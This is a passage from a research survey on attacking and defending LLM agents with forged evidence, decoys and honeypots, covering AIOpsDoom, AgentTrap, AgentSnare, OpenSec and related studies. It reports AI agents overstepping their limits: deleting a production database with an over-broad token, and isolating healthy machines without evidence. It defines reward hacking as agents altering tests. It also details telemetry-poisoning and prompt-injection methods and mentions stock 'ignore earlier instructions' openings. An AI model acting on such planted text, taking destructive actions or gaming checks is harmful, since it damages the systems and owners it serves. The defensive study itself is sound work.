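This means that x² and A leave the same remainder when divided by N. The defender multiplies two prime numbers to get N and chooses A so that no solution exists. If N = 7 × 11 = 77 and A = 6, x² would have to leave a remainder of 6 when divided by 7, but squares leave only 0, 1, 2 or 4. Anyone who knows the factor 7 can confirm this quickly. Someone who knows only N could try all 77 remainders, but with very large primes there are too many to try, and mathematicians know of no efficient method without the factors.

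The condition must also look ordinary, because an agent may skip a path if the condition guarding it is obviously strange. RedHerring therefore adapts each decoy to the project's code and naming style.

In tests on 33 open-source projects with five models, the decoys reduced the number of real vulnerabilities found by 38.7% to 60.4%. Agents spent 30.6% to 51.5% of their generated tokens on checking decoys. Warning an agent that decoys might be present helped only somewhat, since a warned agent still found 37.2% fewer real vulnerabilities in code with decoys than in the original code.

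The protection depends on the attacker having a limited budget, and a richer attacker could make up for much of the lost effort. The decoys would also slow friendly reviewers. A company can give its own agents a list of them, but if an open-source project shared such a list with every volunteer, attackers might get it too.

### AgentTrap's changing replies

Unlike a decoy in source code, AgentTrap's decoy endpoints can respond to what the agent does. Wang and colleagues call them sentinel endpoints and made sure that an automated search could find them. When an agent visits one, a language model writes replies based on the agent's earlier requests and the state of the real application, which keeps the false information consistent across replies.

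AgentTrap first gives an agent only a limited hint of a flaw, because an early visit might be part of a broad survey. It makes the flaw look more promising only if the agent keeps probing and refines its requests. Eventually it replies that privileged access requires an API key. Some agents then searched their own computers for a key and submitted it as a possible way in. Because the key is presented as part of the exploit, an agent can fall for the trap while pursuing its original goal.

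Wang and colleagues tested eight penetration-testing agents with two models each, running every agent-model pair three times. The agent could retrieve a secret string by exploiting a real SQL injection flaw at a separate address.

| Agent | Models | Real-target successes without a defence | Real-target successes with AgentTrap | API keys captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAI | DeepSeek-V4 Flash and Pro | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 5 |
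| pentestagent | DeepSeek-V4 Flash and Pro | 5 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 4 |
| PentestGPT | Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 0 |
| Strix | DeepSeek-V4 Flash and Pro | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 0 |
| AIDA | Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 0 |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 0 |
| pentest-ai | DeepSeek-V4 Flash and Pro | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 0 |
| PentAGI | DeepSeek-V4 Flash and Pro | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 0 |
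| All agents | | 46 of 48 | 38 of 48 | 9 |

CAI and pentestagent account for six of the eight lost successes and all nine captured keys. The other six agents went from 35 successes to 33, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Results can vary widely with so few runs. For example, PentestGPT with Sonnet 5 failed all three times against a decoy with a fixed reply but succeeded twice against AgentTrap, which was meant to be harder.

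Escalating according to the agent's behaviour worked better than a simpler version that asked for the key after three interactions. Against the simpler version, agents reached the real target in 43 runs and revealed five keys. Against the fixed reply, they reached it in 44 runs and revealed no keys.

A captured key didn't always mean the real target was safe. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, pentestagent found the real flaw in all three runs but also gave up its key in one of them. In all six runs that paired the smaller Flash model with CAI or pentestagent, the agent gave up its key and missed the real target.

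AIDA, Claude Code and PentestGPT kept their keys because the model recognised the request as an attempt to steal credentials and refused. All three ran only on Claude models, so the experiment can't show whether Claude would also have refused inside CAI. CAI told its model to inspect replies for malicious content, but the model still treated the key as part of an exploit.

Strix runs its attack tools in a sandbox that can't reach the process holding the API key, so the agent couldn't have revealed the key even if it had believed the decoy. It could still have wasted time on the decoy or missed the real flaw.

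## Forged telemetry that leads defensive agents to harmful remedies

A penetration-testing agent that relies on a false result usually wastes effort or misses a flaw. An agent that repairs or defends a company's systems can do more damage because it has permission to restart services, change settings, install software and disconnect machines. If it acts on a false account of what went wrong, it may apply a remedy that harms those systems.

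A repair can cause harm even without an attacker. Landymore's *Claude Deleted a Company's Entire Database* describes an incident at PocketOS, a software company whose coding agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine task, the agent found a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume, which held the production database. It used an access token that had broader authority than anyone at the company knew. The deletion took nine seconds, and the hosting company later restored the data. The account comes from PocketOS's founder, who relied heavily on the agent's own explanation, so it is weak evidence about why the agent acted, but it does show how much harm a repair can do when the agent has enough authority.

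An attacker can exploit an agent's authority to act by supplying a false diagnosis. Help Net Security's *When your AI assistant has the keys to production* (2026) describes IT operations agents as confused deputies, because they have legitimate access to production systems but base their decisions on tickets, runbooks and logs that outsiders can influence. Requiring the agent to support its diagnosis with evidence doesn't solve the problem, because it may still act wrongly if the evidence is false or incomplete, as *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) points out.

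### How AIOpsDoom works

The three researchers who built Mantis later worked with colleagues at RSAC Labs on an attack against operations agents. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues call it AIOpsDoom in *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, first released in August 2025. "AIOps" means AI for IT operations. The attacker is an outsider who doesn't know which model the agent uses, what the application records, or whether a person approves the agent's repairs.

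The attacker first scans the target to learn which services it exposes and what software they run, then chooses a remedy that would weaken the target, such as downgrading a database to a version with a known flaw. The attacker then writes a short text that attributes some errors to a false but plausible cause and recommends the remedy.

Next, the text has to reach the telemetry. An outsider can't edit the logs, but applications often record a failed request with the input that caused it, because engineers need that input to find the fault. AIOpsDoom therefore finds the pages and forms that accept input and sends them faulty requests with the text in every field it can safely change. On a practice social network, for example, it sends a request to follow a user whose name is the planted text. No such user exists, so the application logs an error that repeats the name. In one run on this network,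 120 requests produced 29 telemetry records containing the text.

AIOpsDoom, unlike most intrusions, benefits from setting off an alarm, because many operations agents start work only when an alert fires. Its burst of failed requests can trigger the alert, which in the experiments fired after more than 100 web errors within 60 seconds. The agent then searched the metrics, logs and traces for a cause and found the planted text among the errors it was investigating.

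If the agent accepts the false cause, it proposes the attacker's remedy. Depending on the set-up, the same agent, another agent or a person carries it out. The attacker can then exploit the weakness the remedy introduced.

The planted text is false feedback because it gives a false cause for the errors, but it also recommends an action, which makes it similar to prompt injection.

### What "adversarial reward-hacking" means

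Pasquini and colleagues call this technique adversarial reward-hacking. The attacker plants a plausible but false explanation of the incident, with a matching fix that serves the attacker. The agent keeps its original goal of resolving the incident, and the fix gives it an easy way to do so.

The term comes from reward hacking, which *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) defines as an agent getting a high reward by exploiting weaknesses in how its work is evaluated, without accomplishing the intended task. For example, a coding agent trained to pass tests might alter the tests. Developers usually leave such flaws in the scoring by accident, and reinforcement learning can then strengthen the behaviour by rewarding it.

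In AIOpsDoom, the attacker creates the shortcut by falsifying evidence, without exploiting a scoring flaw or affecting the model's training. The agent need not receive any reward for taking the shortcut. The name also suggests that agents choose the remedy because it takes little effort, but the experiments didn't test this. An agent that simply believed the false cause would propose the same fix.

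### Results from 180 trials

Pasquini and colleagues used three applications from AIOpsLab: a social network, an astronomy equipment shop and a hotel booking service. They tested two agent designs. ReAct alternates between reasoning and actions, while Flash also supervises the workflow and can draw on past failures. Each design ran on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The attacker tried to get the agent to apply one of three remedies: adding a hostile software source, downgrading a service to a vulnerable version, or weakening a security setting. The researchers ran each of the 36 combinations five times.

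| Condition | Setting | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Application | SocialNet | 97% |
| Application | AstronomyShop | 92% |
| Application | HotelReservation | 82% |
| Agent design | ReAct | 91% |
| Agent design | Flash | 89% |
| Model | GPT-4o | 96% |
| Model | GPT-4.1 | 84% |
| Remedy | Hostile software source | 88% |
| Remedy | Weaker security setting | 88% |
| Remedy | Downgrade | 93% |

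The average success rate was 90%. An attack counted as successful if another language model judged that the agent's proposed remedy matched the attacker's. The rate therefore measures harmful proposals, some of which a human reviewer might have rejected. The researchers checked 20 of the model's judgements by hand and found no errors.

HotelReservation was the hardest target because an outsider could add text only to its traces, which recorded the web addresses of requests. In web addresses, codes replace spaces and many other characters, and the agent often ignored the resulting text. AstronomyShop produced a large amount of telemetry that the attacker couldn't influence, so the agent was less likely to read a planted record. Only 5.5% of the attacker's requests to AstronomyShop left planted text in the telemetry, compared with about 22% for HotelReservation. The attack still worked more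 often on AstronomyShop, so a few readable records seem to have been more useful to the attacker than a larger number of garbled ones.

GPT-4.1 was more likely than GPT-4o to notice that the planted records looked broken and contained advice that didn't belong in a log. Even so, the attack succeeded in 82.2% of runs against Flash with GPT-4.1, the strongest combination. The attack also worked without an alert, succeeding in 11 of 15 runs when this combination inspected the three applications on a schedule.

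For comparison, Pasquini and colleagues put ordinary prompt injections in the same fields. They combined the harmful remedy with ten standard openings, such as an order to ignore earlier instructions, and tried each one three times. None worked, and the agent recognised the activity as malicious in just over half the runs. The researchers tested this only on SocialNet with ReAct and GPT-4o, but that was the easiest combination to attack, so the standard injections would probably have done no better elsewhere.

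The comparison doesn't show why the false diagnosis worked. The ordinary injections added a suspicious order and left out the false cause, and either change could have made them fail. A test that gave the harmful remedy with neither the order nor the cause would help separate the two effects. One of the ten openings falsely claimed to come from a developer debugging the system, and it failed too, although false claims of authority had worked best in Pandey and Bhujang's experiments on undefended log classification.

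The applications themselves had no faults, which probably helped the attacker. The errors came from the attacker's requests, so the correct diagnosis was that somebody was probing the site. In a system with a real fault, the agent would have to weigh the planted explanation against evidence of the true cause. But engineers under pressure to end an outage might accept a proposed fix more readily.

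Filters for planted instructions missed most or all of these texts. In response, the same team built AIOpsShield, which replaces text from outsiders with neutral labels before the agent reads the telemetry.

### True details in a false diagnosis

Some attacks depend on a person approving the repair. Pasquini and colleagues found that agents often added true details to the false diagnosis. In one run, the planted text attributed errors to the web server's lack of support for the site's encryption settings. The agent looked up the server's exact version, which wasn't in the planted text, and wrote that this outdated version was causing the errors.

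The detail makes the report look carefully investigated, and a reviewer who confirms the version number may then trust the rest. But the correct number shows only that the agent examined the server. A useful check would have to test whether the version caused the errors, for example by finding out whether the same server had handled ordinary requests without trouble.

Pasquini and colleagues argue that such details make a harmful remedy more likely to pass both human review and automated assessment. This is plausible, but they didn't test it on reviewers. An experienced engineer might notice that a missing page has little to do with encryption settings, while someone reading only the agent's summary would have less reason to doubt the remedy.

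### Evidence from newer models

GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are old models by late 2026. LogJack, from April 2026, is the closest test on newer models because many of its planted texts also pair a plausible error with a harmful fix. When Shah let agents make repairs, the two Claude models rarely or never issued the planted command, but Gemini 2.5 Pro issued it word for word in 53.8% of trials, Qwen3 Coder Next in 33.1% and Kimi K2.5 in 11.9%. Devstral 2 justified one planted command by saying that the logs documented the resolution.

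Six of LogJack's texts would have made the agent run an attacker's code. Gemini 2.5 Pro tried to run it in 29 of 30 trials. Six of the eight models tried at least once, and the two Claude models never did.

The attack success rates for GPT-4o, 52.5% in LogJack and 96% in AIOpsDoom, measure different things. LogJack counted only exact copies of the planted command, while AIOpsDoom counted any proposed remedy with the same effect. AIOpsDoom's attacker also caused the errors that the false diagnosis explained, which probably made it more convincing. The newer Claude models may therefore be more vulnerable to a full AIOpsDoom attack than their LogJack results suggest.

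Researchers have since used similar methods on other tools. In Tenet's attack on coding agents, the fake Sentry errors included a "Resolution" section that imitated Sentry's own advice, according to The Next Web's *Agentjacking*. Huntress' *From Black Hat to DEF CON* covers an August 2026 talk about attacking agents through requests that a web firewall had blocked. Blocking a request protects the website, but an agent can still read text from the request in the firewall's records.

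### Containment of the wrong target

A security response agent may do harm by isolating a healthy server or blocking a legitimate website. *OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) measured this with simulated intrusions. In each episode, the attacker sends a phishing email, uses stolen credentials, moves to another machine, reaches sensitive data and tries to send it out. A language model plays the attacker under fixed rules. The defending agent has 15 steps to search logs, read emails and alerts, isolate machines, block domains, reset accounts and submit a report.

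Barnes scores only the actions the agent takes, not those it recommends in its report. The false-positive rate is the share of episodes in which the agent contained at least one wrong target. Every episode includes a real attack, so this rate doesn't measure how often an agent would act when there is no attack.

Barnes tested four models in 40 episodes each and found false-positive rates from 45% to 82.5%. In *frontier security agents lack restraint* (2026), Barnes added four more models, which appear in the last four rows of the table. The fourth column shows the number of episodes with a wrong target divided by the number in which the agent contained anything.

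| Model | Contained any target | Contained a wrong target | Wrong-target share when it acted | Evidence-gated action rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 83% | 37.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 72% | 39.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 75% | 57.5% | 77% | 42.9% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 92.5% | 65% | 70% | 54.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 92.5% | 93% | 72.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 97.5% | 98% | 62.6% |
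| GPT-5.2 Codex | 97.5% | 60% | 62% | 35.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 52.5% | 45% | 86% | 26.7% |

Barnes describes Sonnet 4.5 as showing some restraint because its false-positive rate was much lower than GPT-5.2's. Most of that difference came from episodes in which Sonnet 4.5 took no containment action. When it acted, it contained a wrong target in 72% of episodes, compared with 83% for GPT-5.2. With so few episodes, chance could explain that gap.

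Wrong containment actions were still less common than correct ones. GPT-5.2 took about 0.45 wrong actions for every correct one, and Opus 4.6, the worst model on this measure, took 0.79. These agents usually found the real threat but also blocked or isolated something harmless.

The exact rates may not be stable, since an earlier version of the paper reported false-positive rates from 72% to 97% for the first four models. *The OpenSec Incident Response Calibration Index* (2026) also reports that Kimi K2.5 used extended reasoning by default, while Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 used none. The Claude models might have done better with it turned on.

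### The evidence-gated action rate

Barnes also measured whether agents looked for evidence before acting. The evidence-gated action rate, or EGAR, is

EGAR = containment actions preceded by trusted evidence about the target / all containment actions

If an agent isolates a server before retrieving any trusted record that mentions it, the action doesn't count as evidence-gated, even if the server really was compromised. EGAR ranged from 37.5% to 54.2% for the first four models. GPT-5.2 had the lowest score, which means it took 62.5% of its containment actions without first retrieving trusted evidence about the target.

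EGAR measures whether the agent retrieved evidence about a target before acting on it, so a high rate doesn't mean that the agent judged the evidence well. Sonnet 4.6 had the highest rate, 72.2%, yet contained a wrong target in 92.5% of episodes. If an agent retrieved a record of ordinary visits to a billing website and then blocked the site, that record could count as evidence. A stricter measure would require the evidence to support the action.

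The measure also relies on the simulator labelling each piece of evidence as untrusted, corroborated or verified. In a real intrusion, the agent or its harness would have to work out which records the intruder could have changed. If the harness labelled a forged record as trusted, an agent could act on it and still have a perfect EGAR.

Barnes noticed during development that models were less willing to contain anything when the evidence lacked realistic labels for source and trust. Barnes doesn't report a controlled comparison, but the observation suggests that adding such labels could make agents act more often without making them more accurate.

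### Whether planted text caused the wrong actions

OpenSec plants several kinds of text. Crude orders to ignore instructions affected at most 7.5% of episodes for any model. Text that fit the investigation, such as fake security advisories and forged log entries, produced violations in 15% to 25% of episodes for the first four models. The rates were higher for the newer Claude models, at 42.5% for Sonnet 4.6 and 45% for Opus 4.6.

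A violation occurs when the agent reads planted text and then makes a tool call that includes something from it, such as a domain name found nowhere else. This definition seems to count a careful agent's search of the logs for the planted domain as a violation. It would miss an agent that read a fake warning, became more suspicious and isolated a healthy server that the warning hadn't named. The higher violation rates for the newer Claude models therefore don't prove that the planted text did more harm to their decisions.

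OpenSec can't show how much of the needless containment came from planted text, because every scenario contained some. To measure the text's effect, Barnes would have to run the same incidents without it and compare the false-positive rates. Episodes without any attack would also show how readily the agents act on harmless activity.

GPT-5.2's mistakes may have another cause. It repeatedly isolated the same type of machine in the attack path and blocked ordinary billing and human resources sites. Barnes thinks it had learned to associate such targets with intrusions and acted on that association before checking. This would cause wrong actions even without planted text, though hostile evidence could make them more frequent.

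Shah's LogJack tests show why attack trials should be compared with harmless controls. Opus 4.6 issued a dangerous command in 15.6% of trials with planted instructions and in 18% of trials on harmless control records. Without the controls, a reader might have attributed every dangerous command in the attack trials to the attacker. Opus did sometimes issue the planted command itself, but it also tended to attempt risky repairs when nobody had planted anything.

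### Needless containment and missed attacks

Barnes's scoring system subtracts points when an agent contains the wrong target but does not penalise it for failing to contain a real one. Barnes chose this to focus on needless action and plans to penalise missed containment later. For a company, which mistake is worse depends on the target.

Suppose p is the probability that a machine is compromised, N is the cost of isolating it if it is healthy, and M is the cost that isolation would prevent if it is compromised. Isolation has the lower expected cost when

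p > N / (N + M)

A high false-positive rate alone doesn't prove that an agent has acted unreasonably, as two invented examples show. If isolating a healthy laptop costs $500 and leaving a compromised one connected costs $49,500, the agent should isolate any laptop with more than a 1% chance of being compromised. Most of the laptops it isolates could be healthy, and the rule would still save money. If isolating a healthy payment server costs $50,000 and leaving a compromised one connected costs $150,000, the threshold is 25%.

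Forged evidence lets an attacker raise or lower the agent's estimate of p. An attacker who wants to cause an outage can make a healthy server look compromised, which is easier when the threshold is low. An intruder who wants to stay hidden can make a compromised server look healthy, like the one with the false backup entry, which is easier when the threshold is high. Changing the threshold protects against one attack but increases exposure to the other. Better evidence or a check before the action runs could help against both.

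OpenSec illustrates the trade-off between failing to contain an attack and containing the wrong target. Sonnet 4.5 contained nothing in 15 of its 40 episodes, and the attacker reached the data exfiltration stage in all 15. GPT-5.2 took some containment action in all 40 episodes but contained a wrong target in 33, which is 15 more than Sonnet 4.5's 18. Which model did less harm depends on whether an episode without containment does more harm than one with a wrong action, and on how often GPT-5.2 acted early enough to stop the attack.

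Some damage is also harder to undo. An operator can reconnect an isolated server, although customers may already have lost access to a payment service or a hospital system. The company can't make stolen data secret again. The remedies in AIOpsDoom can be worse than needless isolation because they may give the attacker a new way in, and reversing them won't necessarily remove an attacker who has already used it.

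A response can also cause both kinds of harm at once. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) describes an incident exercise in which the lead agent contained the wrong network gateway. An analyst agent identified the compromised gateway and objected, but the lead replied that it couldn't authorise a change of target and told the analyst to record the disagreement. The wrong decision remained in the final records.

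## Decoy systems that hold an attacking agent

One forged record can be enough to make a response agent isolate the wrong server. Keeping an attacking agent busy for a whole intrusion takes more forged material, because the agent acts on what it finds. Suppose it logs in to a decoy server and finds a settings file containing a database password. It will probably try the password next. If no database responds, both the file and the server look fake. If one does, the agent will try to read its tables, so the decoy needs those too.

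A spoofed environment therefore needs content that is plausible for the particular company and machine. The content must also agree with everything the agent has already seen, including changes the agent made, such as a file it saved. Finally, the agent needs a reason to continue, or it will return to the real target.

### CHeaT's planted text

*Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, USENIX Security 2025) presents an early collection of such tricks. Its tool, CHeaT, plants text in the file names, logs, web pages and settings of real machines. Only one of CHeaT's 15 techniques needs prompt injection, whereas Mantis and context bombs depend on planted instructions or forbidden topics. Most of CHeaT's other techniques give the agent false information.

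Some of the text hides real weaknesses. A log line stating that engineers have fixed all known flaws can lead an agent to stop looking for them, and a false version number can send it after a well-known flaw that the server doesn't have. Other text wastes time. The researchers gave PentestGPT access to a file server where a folder with a tempting name contained 250 nested folders. The agent reached the innermost folder in all 20 trials. In another test, three files formed a loop, each giving the next as the location of a password. GPT-4o noticed the loop but repeated it to double-check. It began inventing hidden files after three rounds and passwords after eight.

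CHeaT can also plant a password containing special characters that a model copies differently than a person would. If someone tries to log in with the model's version, the defender learns that a model read the file.

Ayzenshteyn and colleagues first tested single pieces of planted text on three attacking agents, each running on four models. The text succeeded 55% to 68% of the time, depending on the model. For false information, success meant only that it entered the agent's notes, which doesn't always stop an attack.

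The CHeaT study then ran PentestGPT with GPT-4o against 11 practice machines, three times with ten planted items and three times without. With the items in place, the agent never identified a way in. CHeaT's reported 100% success rate comes from this test, though the agent broke into only seven of the machines without the defence.

Warning the agent about CHeaT's techniques didn't help the attacker much. When the agent's instructions described them, the planted text's success rate fell from 84% to 1%, but the agent also treated 94% of harmless samples as traps, so it would miss most real flaws.

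These results are from models released in 2024, and newer ones are harder to distract. *AgentSnare* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, July 2026) reports a test of 13 planted items modelled on CHeaT and Mantis. Four newer models each attacked 15 web applications, for 60 pairs of model and application. The agents exploited the application in 29 pairs without a defence and in the same 29 with the planted items. Eight items had no visible effect, and the other five each made an agent waste one or two actions.

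Judging from the agents' records, six items seem to have failed because they had nothing to do with what the agent was looking for. Five were easy to disprove, such as a user account missing from the system's list of users, and for the other two the agent already had better evidence from the real target. The test wasn't an exact repeat of CHeaT, because the researchers moved many of the items into web page comments and left out the loops. They were also introducing a rival system. Even so, the planted text changed none of the 60 outcomes, so it is unlikely to be much of a defence on its own.

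### How AgentSnare builds a decoy during the attack

AgentSnare doesn't try to prepare a whole fake server in advance. It creates each part when the agent looks for it.

A proxy in front of the real application adds hints about a maintenance login to places that penetration testers usually check, such as response headers and page comments. The application keeps working normally and keeps its flaw. If the agent follows a hint, it gets a command line on a fake server without needing a password. The fake server has four parts:

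- A ledger lists the facts established so far, such as files, accounts, hosts and any changes the agent has made.
- A graph connects those facts to things the agent could plausibly find next.
- A small language model, called the constructor, writes new material when the agent looks at something that doesn't exist yet.
- A virtual kernel, which is ordinary software that imitates the core of an operating system, checks the constructor's proposals, stores them and answers later commands.

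As before, a_t is the agent's action and h_t its history, though here h_t covers only what happened inside the decoy. Let W_t be the ledger, F_t the part of the graph that the action can reach, and q a description of the real application. The constructor M then produces

(õ_t, ΔW_t) = M(h_t, a_t, W_t, F_t, q)

where õ_t is a proposed reply and ΔW_t contains the new facts needed to support it.

Suppose the agent asks to read the application's settings file, where developers often keep passwords. The ledger has no such file, so the kernel calls the constructor. The graph permits settings and credentials in this file but not, for example, an unrelated way to gain administrator rights. The constructor proposes a file containing the address of an internal database and the login details for a deployment account. It also proposes the underlying facts that the file, the database host and the account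 exist.

The kernel checks whether the reply fits the command and looks like a settings file. It also checks that the new facts don't contradict the ledger, that the reply reveals no real secrets, and that the agent's account has permission to read the file. If the proposal fails, the agent sees an error and the ledger stays as it was. If it passes, the kernel saves the facts, adds the database and the account to the graph, and displays the file.

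When the agent reads the file again, the kernel returns the same text without calling the model. The agent can use the password in the file to connect to the database. The ledger already contains the host and the account, which keeps the database consistent with the file. The constructor only has to generate what the agent finds there.

The constructor has only 4 billion parameters. To train it, Wang and colleagues had a larger model write three possible replies to each command in a simulated attack. A simulated attacker then responded to each reply four times, and the reply that most often kept the attacker inside the decoy became a training example. The finished system took about 0.16 seconds per command, even with 32 attackers connected at once.

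### Delay, Divert and Defuse

Wang and colleagues used three measures of how well a decoy holds an agent. T is the number of tool calls in a run, and τ is the call on which the agent first enters the decoy.

Delay = calls to the decoy / T

Divert = calls to the decoy after τ / (T − τ)

Defuse = completion reports based on decoy evidence / all valid completion reports

In a hypothetical run, an agent makes 100 calls, enters the decoy on call 20 and sends 48 of the remaining 80 calls there. Divert is 48/80, or 60%. Delay is 49/100, or 49%, because it also counts the entry call. If the agent reports success four times and three of those reports rely on files from the decoy, Defuse is 75%.

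The 15 applications came from CVE-Bench, a collection of web applications with real, published flaws. The attacker was PentestGPT with Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, MiniMax M3 or GLM-5.3. Each model had three attempts at each application, with up to 200 tool calls per attempt, and the application counted as exploited if any attempt succeeded. For comparison, the researchers put two other decoys behind the same maintenance login: Cowrie, a widely used honeypot with a fixed file system, and HoneyLLMd, which uses a language model to adapt its replies.

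| Defence | Delay | Divert | Defuse | Real targets exploited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 29 of 60 |
| Planted text | – | – | – | 29 of 60 |
| Cowrie | 15.6% | 19.9% | 28.9% | 19 of 60 |
| HoneyLLMd | 28.4% | 34.3% | 71.4% | 13 of 60 |
| AgentSnare | 49.9% | 57.2% | 89.5% | 0 of 60 |

By AgentSnare's Defuse score, 648 of 724 completion reports relied on evidence from the decoy. An attacker who believed such a report might stop attacking.

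The zero in the last column is impressive but fragile. The real flaw remained open, and half of the agents' calls went somewhere other than the decoy. The defence worked because the agents favoured the decoy over the real flaw within their limit on calls, and a criminal could allow more than the test's 200 calls or three attempts. Only the 29 pairs that the agents had exploited without a defence tested AgentSnare. If it had a 10% chance of failing on each of them, it would still record no failures about 5% of the time.

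A separate test, with MiniMax-M3.1-Flash as the attacking agent's model, examined what the ledger and kernel contribute. When GPT-6 Luna wrote each reply without them, the agent exploited four of the 15 applications. With them, it exploited one and made a larger share of its calls to the decoy. The difference in exploits could be chance, because there were so few applications. Against the full AgentSnare system, which uses a much smaller trained model, the agent exploited none. A GPT-5.4 agent designed to recognise decoys also exploited none against the full system, although it exploited only three when there was no defence.

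### Moving the attacker to a copy

AgentSnare and AgentTrap both leave the real flaw within the agent's reach. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, November 2026) tests a system that puts the flaw out of reach. Once the system classifies a visitor as an attacker with sufficient confidence, it sends all of that visitor's later requests to an isolated copy of the application. Researchers described versions of this general idea for human attackers and ordinary malware in 2005 and 2014.

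Before the application goes online, two Claude Opus 4.8 agents prepare the defence. One reads the code and lists up to ten places where an attack seems likely. The other designs lures, such as fake pages and fake credentials. During an attack, a router follows fixed rules without using a model. It marks a visitor as suspect after a burst of requests for missing pages or a request that resembles a known kind of attack. It confirms the visitor as an attacker if they use a fake credential, open a fake page or attack one of the predicted places.

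The copy has its own storage and a fake secret but runs the same software as the original, so the defender gets most of the consistency without extra work. The copy already has a working database, for example, whereas AgentSnare must generate a believable one.

Roh and colleagues tested the system on 40 tasks from CVE-Bench and 20 new ones. The attackers were Opus 4.8 and ARTEX, an open-source attack framework that ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash in these tests. ARTEX was released in July 2026, and criminals and spies were using it by late August.

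| Attacker and tasks | Real target compromised, no defence | Real target compromised, with defence | Exploit worked only on the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, 40 tasks | 26 | 5 | Not recorded |
| ARTEX, same 40 tasks | 20 | 0 | 14 |
| ARTEX, 20 new tasks | 15 | 0 | 12 |

Nine of ARTEX's first 40 tasks had no valid run with the defence, mostly because the agent used a forbidden web tool. None of the recorded invalid runs compromised the real target either. The Opus 4.8 result is not fully independent, because the researchers designed the defence using observations of that model on those tasks.

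The last column shows that the exploit often still worked but reached a decoy instead of the real application. The real application is therefore at risk mainly before the router confirms the attacker, which typically took five or six requests and less than half a minute for ARTEX. But the predicted location of the flaw was correct in only 22 of 39 plans for the CVE-Bench tasks. In the other cases, protection depended on the agent first touching a lure or attacking another predicted location, so an agent that went straight to the flaw might get through. In one run, ARTEX sent 31,409 requests to a page that didn't exist before it opened a decoy.

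Roh and colleagues also tried a version with stricter rules and a model that added new decoys during the attack. Opus 4.8's successes fell from five to one, which could be chance, and ARTEX had none even without these changes. New material matters more in AgentSnare, where the agent can leave at any time. In Roh and colleagues' system, the router keeps the agent on the copy even if it stops pursuing the decoys.

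ARTEX reported a planted secret as genuine in 30 of 120 defended tasks. In five of those reports, it also identified something else as a decoy. Once, it worked out from a failed login that a leaked administrator password was fake, then reported a secret key from the same file as real. Opus 4.8 never submitted a planted secret in 80 defended runs, though its instructions had asked it to note any decoys it saw.

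The study didn't compare sending attackers to a copy with blocking them. Having the router return an error to every confirmed attacker might have protected the real application just as well. A copy may have other advantages, which the experiment didn't measure. An attacker who thinks the exploit worked has less reason to try again from a new address, and the defender can study the exploit.

Recognising the same attacker across requests would also be harder on the open internet. In the tests, each attacker had a separate entry point to the application, but a real one could change address and start again as a new visitor. A customer mistaken for an attacker would stay on the copy, because the router never moves anyone back. A simple program that followed links was never confirmed as an attacker in 117 runs, but it didn't log in, search or upload anything.

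### Removing the weakness

In *Optional Traps*, also from November, Ghifiardi (2026) asked what decoys add once an owner has fixed a known flaw. The target was a small invented service whose debug page leaked the key to its records. Ghifiardi told the attacking agent where to find the debug page and the records, then ran 20 sessions in each of three conditions.

| Debug page | Sessions with stolen records | Sessions in which the attacker lost access |
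|---|---|---|
| Leaks the real key | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Closed | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Gives out a canary key | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Closing the page stopped the theft. The canary key stopped no additional thefts, but when an agent tried to use it, the system detected the attack and cut the agent off. Ghifiardi concludes that fixing the weakness prevented theft and that the decoy served to detect the attack.

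That is the right lesson for a known leak, but the experiment couldn't have shown any further prevention because closing the page had already reduced thefts to zero. The case for decoys is stronger when the owner doesn't know where the flaw is. *Is Cyber Deception a Must-Have This Time?* points out that decoy credentials can reveal an intruder who entered through an unpatched flaw. The defenders in the AgentSnare and Gingerbread House tests were in that position, since nobody told them which flaw the attacker would use.

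Ghifiardi's first trial also shows that placement matters. The decoys sat beside the leak instead of replacing it, and in both sessions with decoys, the agent took the real key, exported the records in six requests and never touched a decoy. Two sessions are very little evidence, and agents don't always behave this way. The Straits Times' *Decoys, safe AI hacking help cyberdefenders counter AI-powered attacks* reports that the security company Horizon3 found that 21 models fell for decoys 78.5% of the time, compared with 37% for human hackers. But an agent that already has what it needs has no reason to explore, which is why Ghifiardi moved the bait to the debug page itself.

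In the most worrying result for defenders, a legitimate agent that had the correct key in its instructions fetched the debug page, used the canary key it found there instead, and lost its access. Canary alerts are reliable only if authorised users leave canaries alone, and a company's own agent may not. Ghifiardi recommends treating the use of bait as strong but not conclusive evidence, and choosing a limited, reversible response such as a 15-minute block.

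This happened to one agent in one trial, so it doesn't show how common the mistake is. All the agents ran on very small models, with 4 billion parameters in the main experiment and in the trial with the legitimate agent, and 9.7 billion in the first trial. A stronger model might have used the key it was given, or found another way to the records after Ghifiardi closed the debug page. In some trials, the small models failed for reasons unrelated to the defence, such as repeatedly requesting an address that didn't exist.

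### Decoys as sensors

A decoy that fails to hold an agent can still provide information about it. In *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2024) wanted to know whether any AI agents were attacking computers on the public internet. They set up deliberately vulnerable servers and planted prompt injections in the login message, some files and the output of common commands.

A conventional attack program can't answer a request that requires understanding, but a language model or a person can. To separate models from people, Reworr and Volkov measured response times. Their own test agents usually replied within 1.7 seconds, while a person needs several seconds to read and type. Their decoy servers recorded 8,130,731 attempts in about three months, and the researchers found eight possible AI agents.

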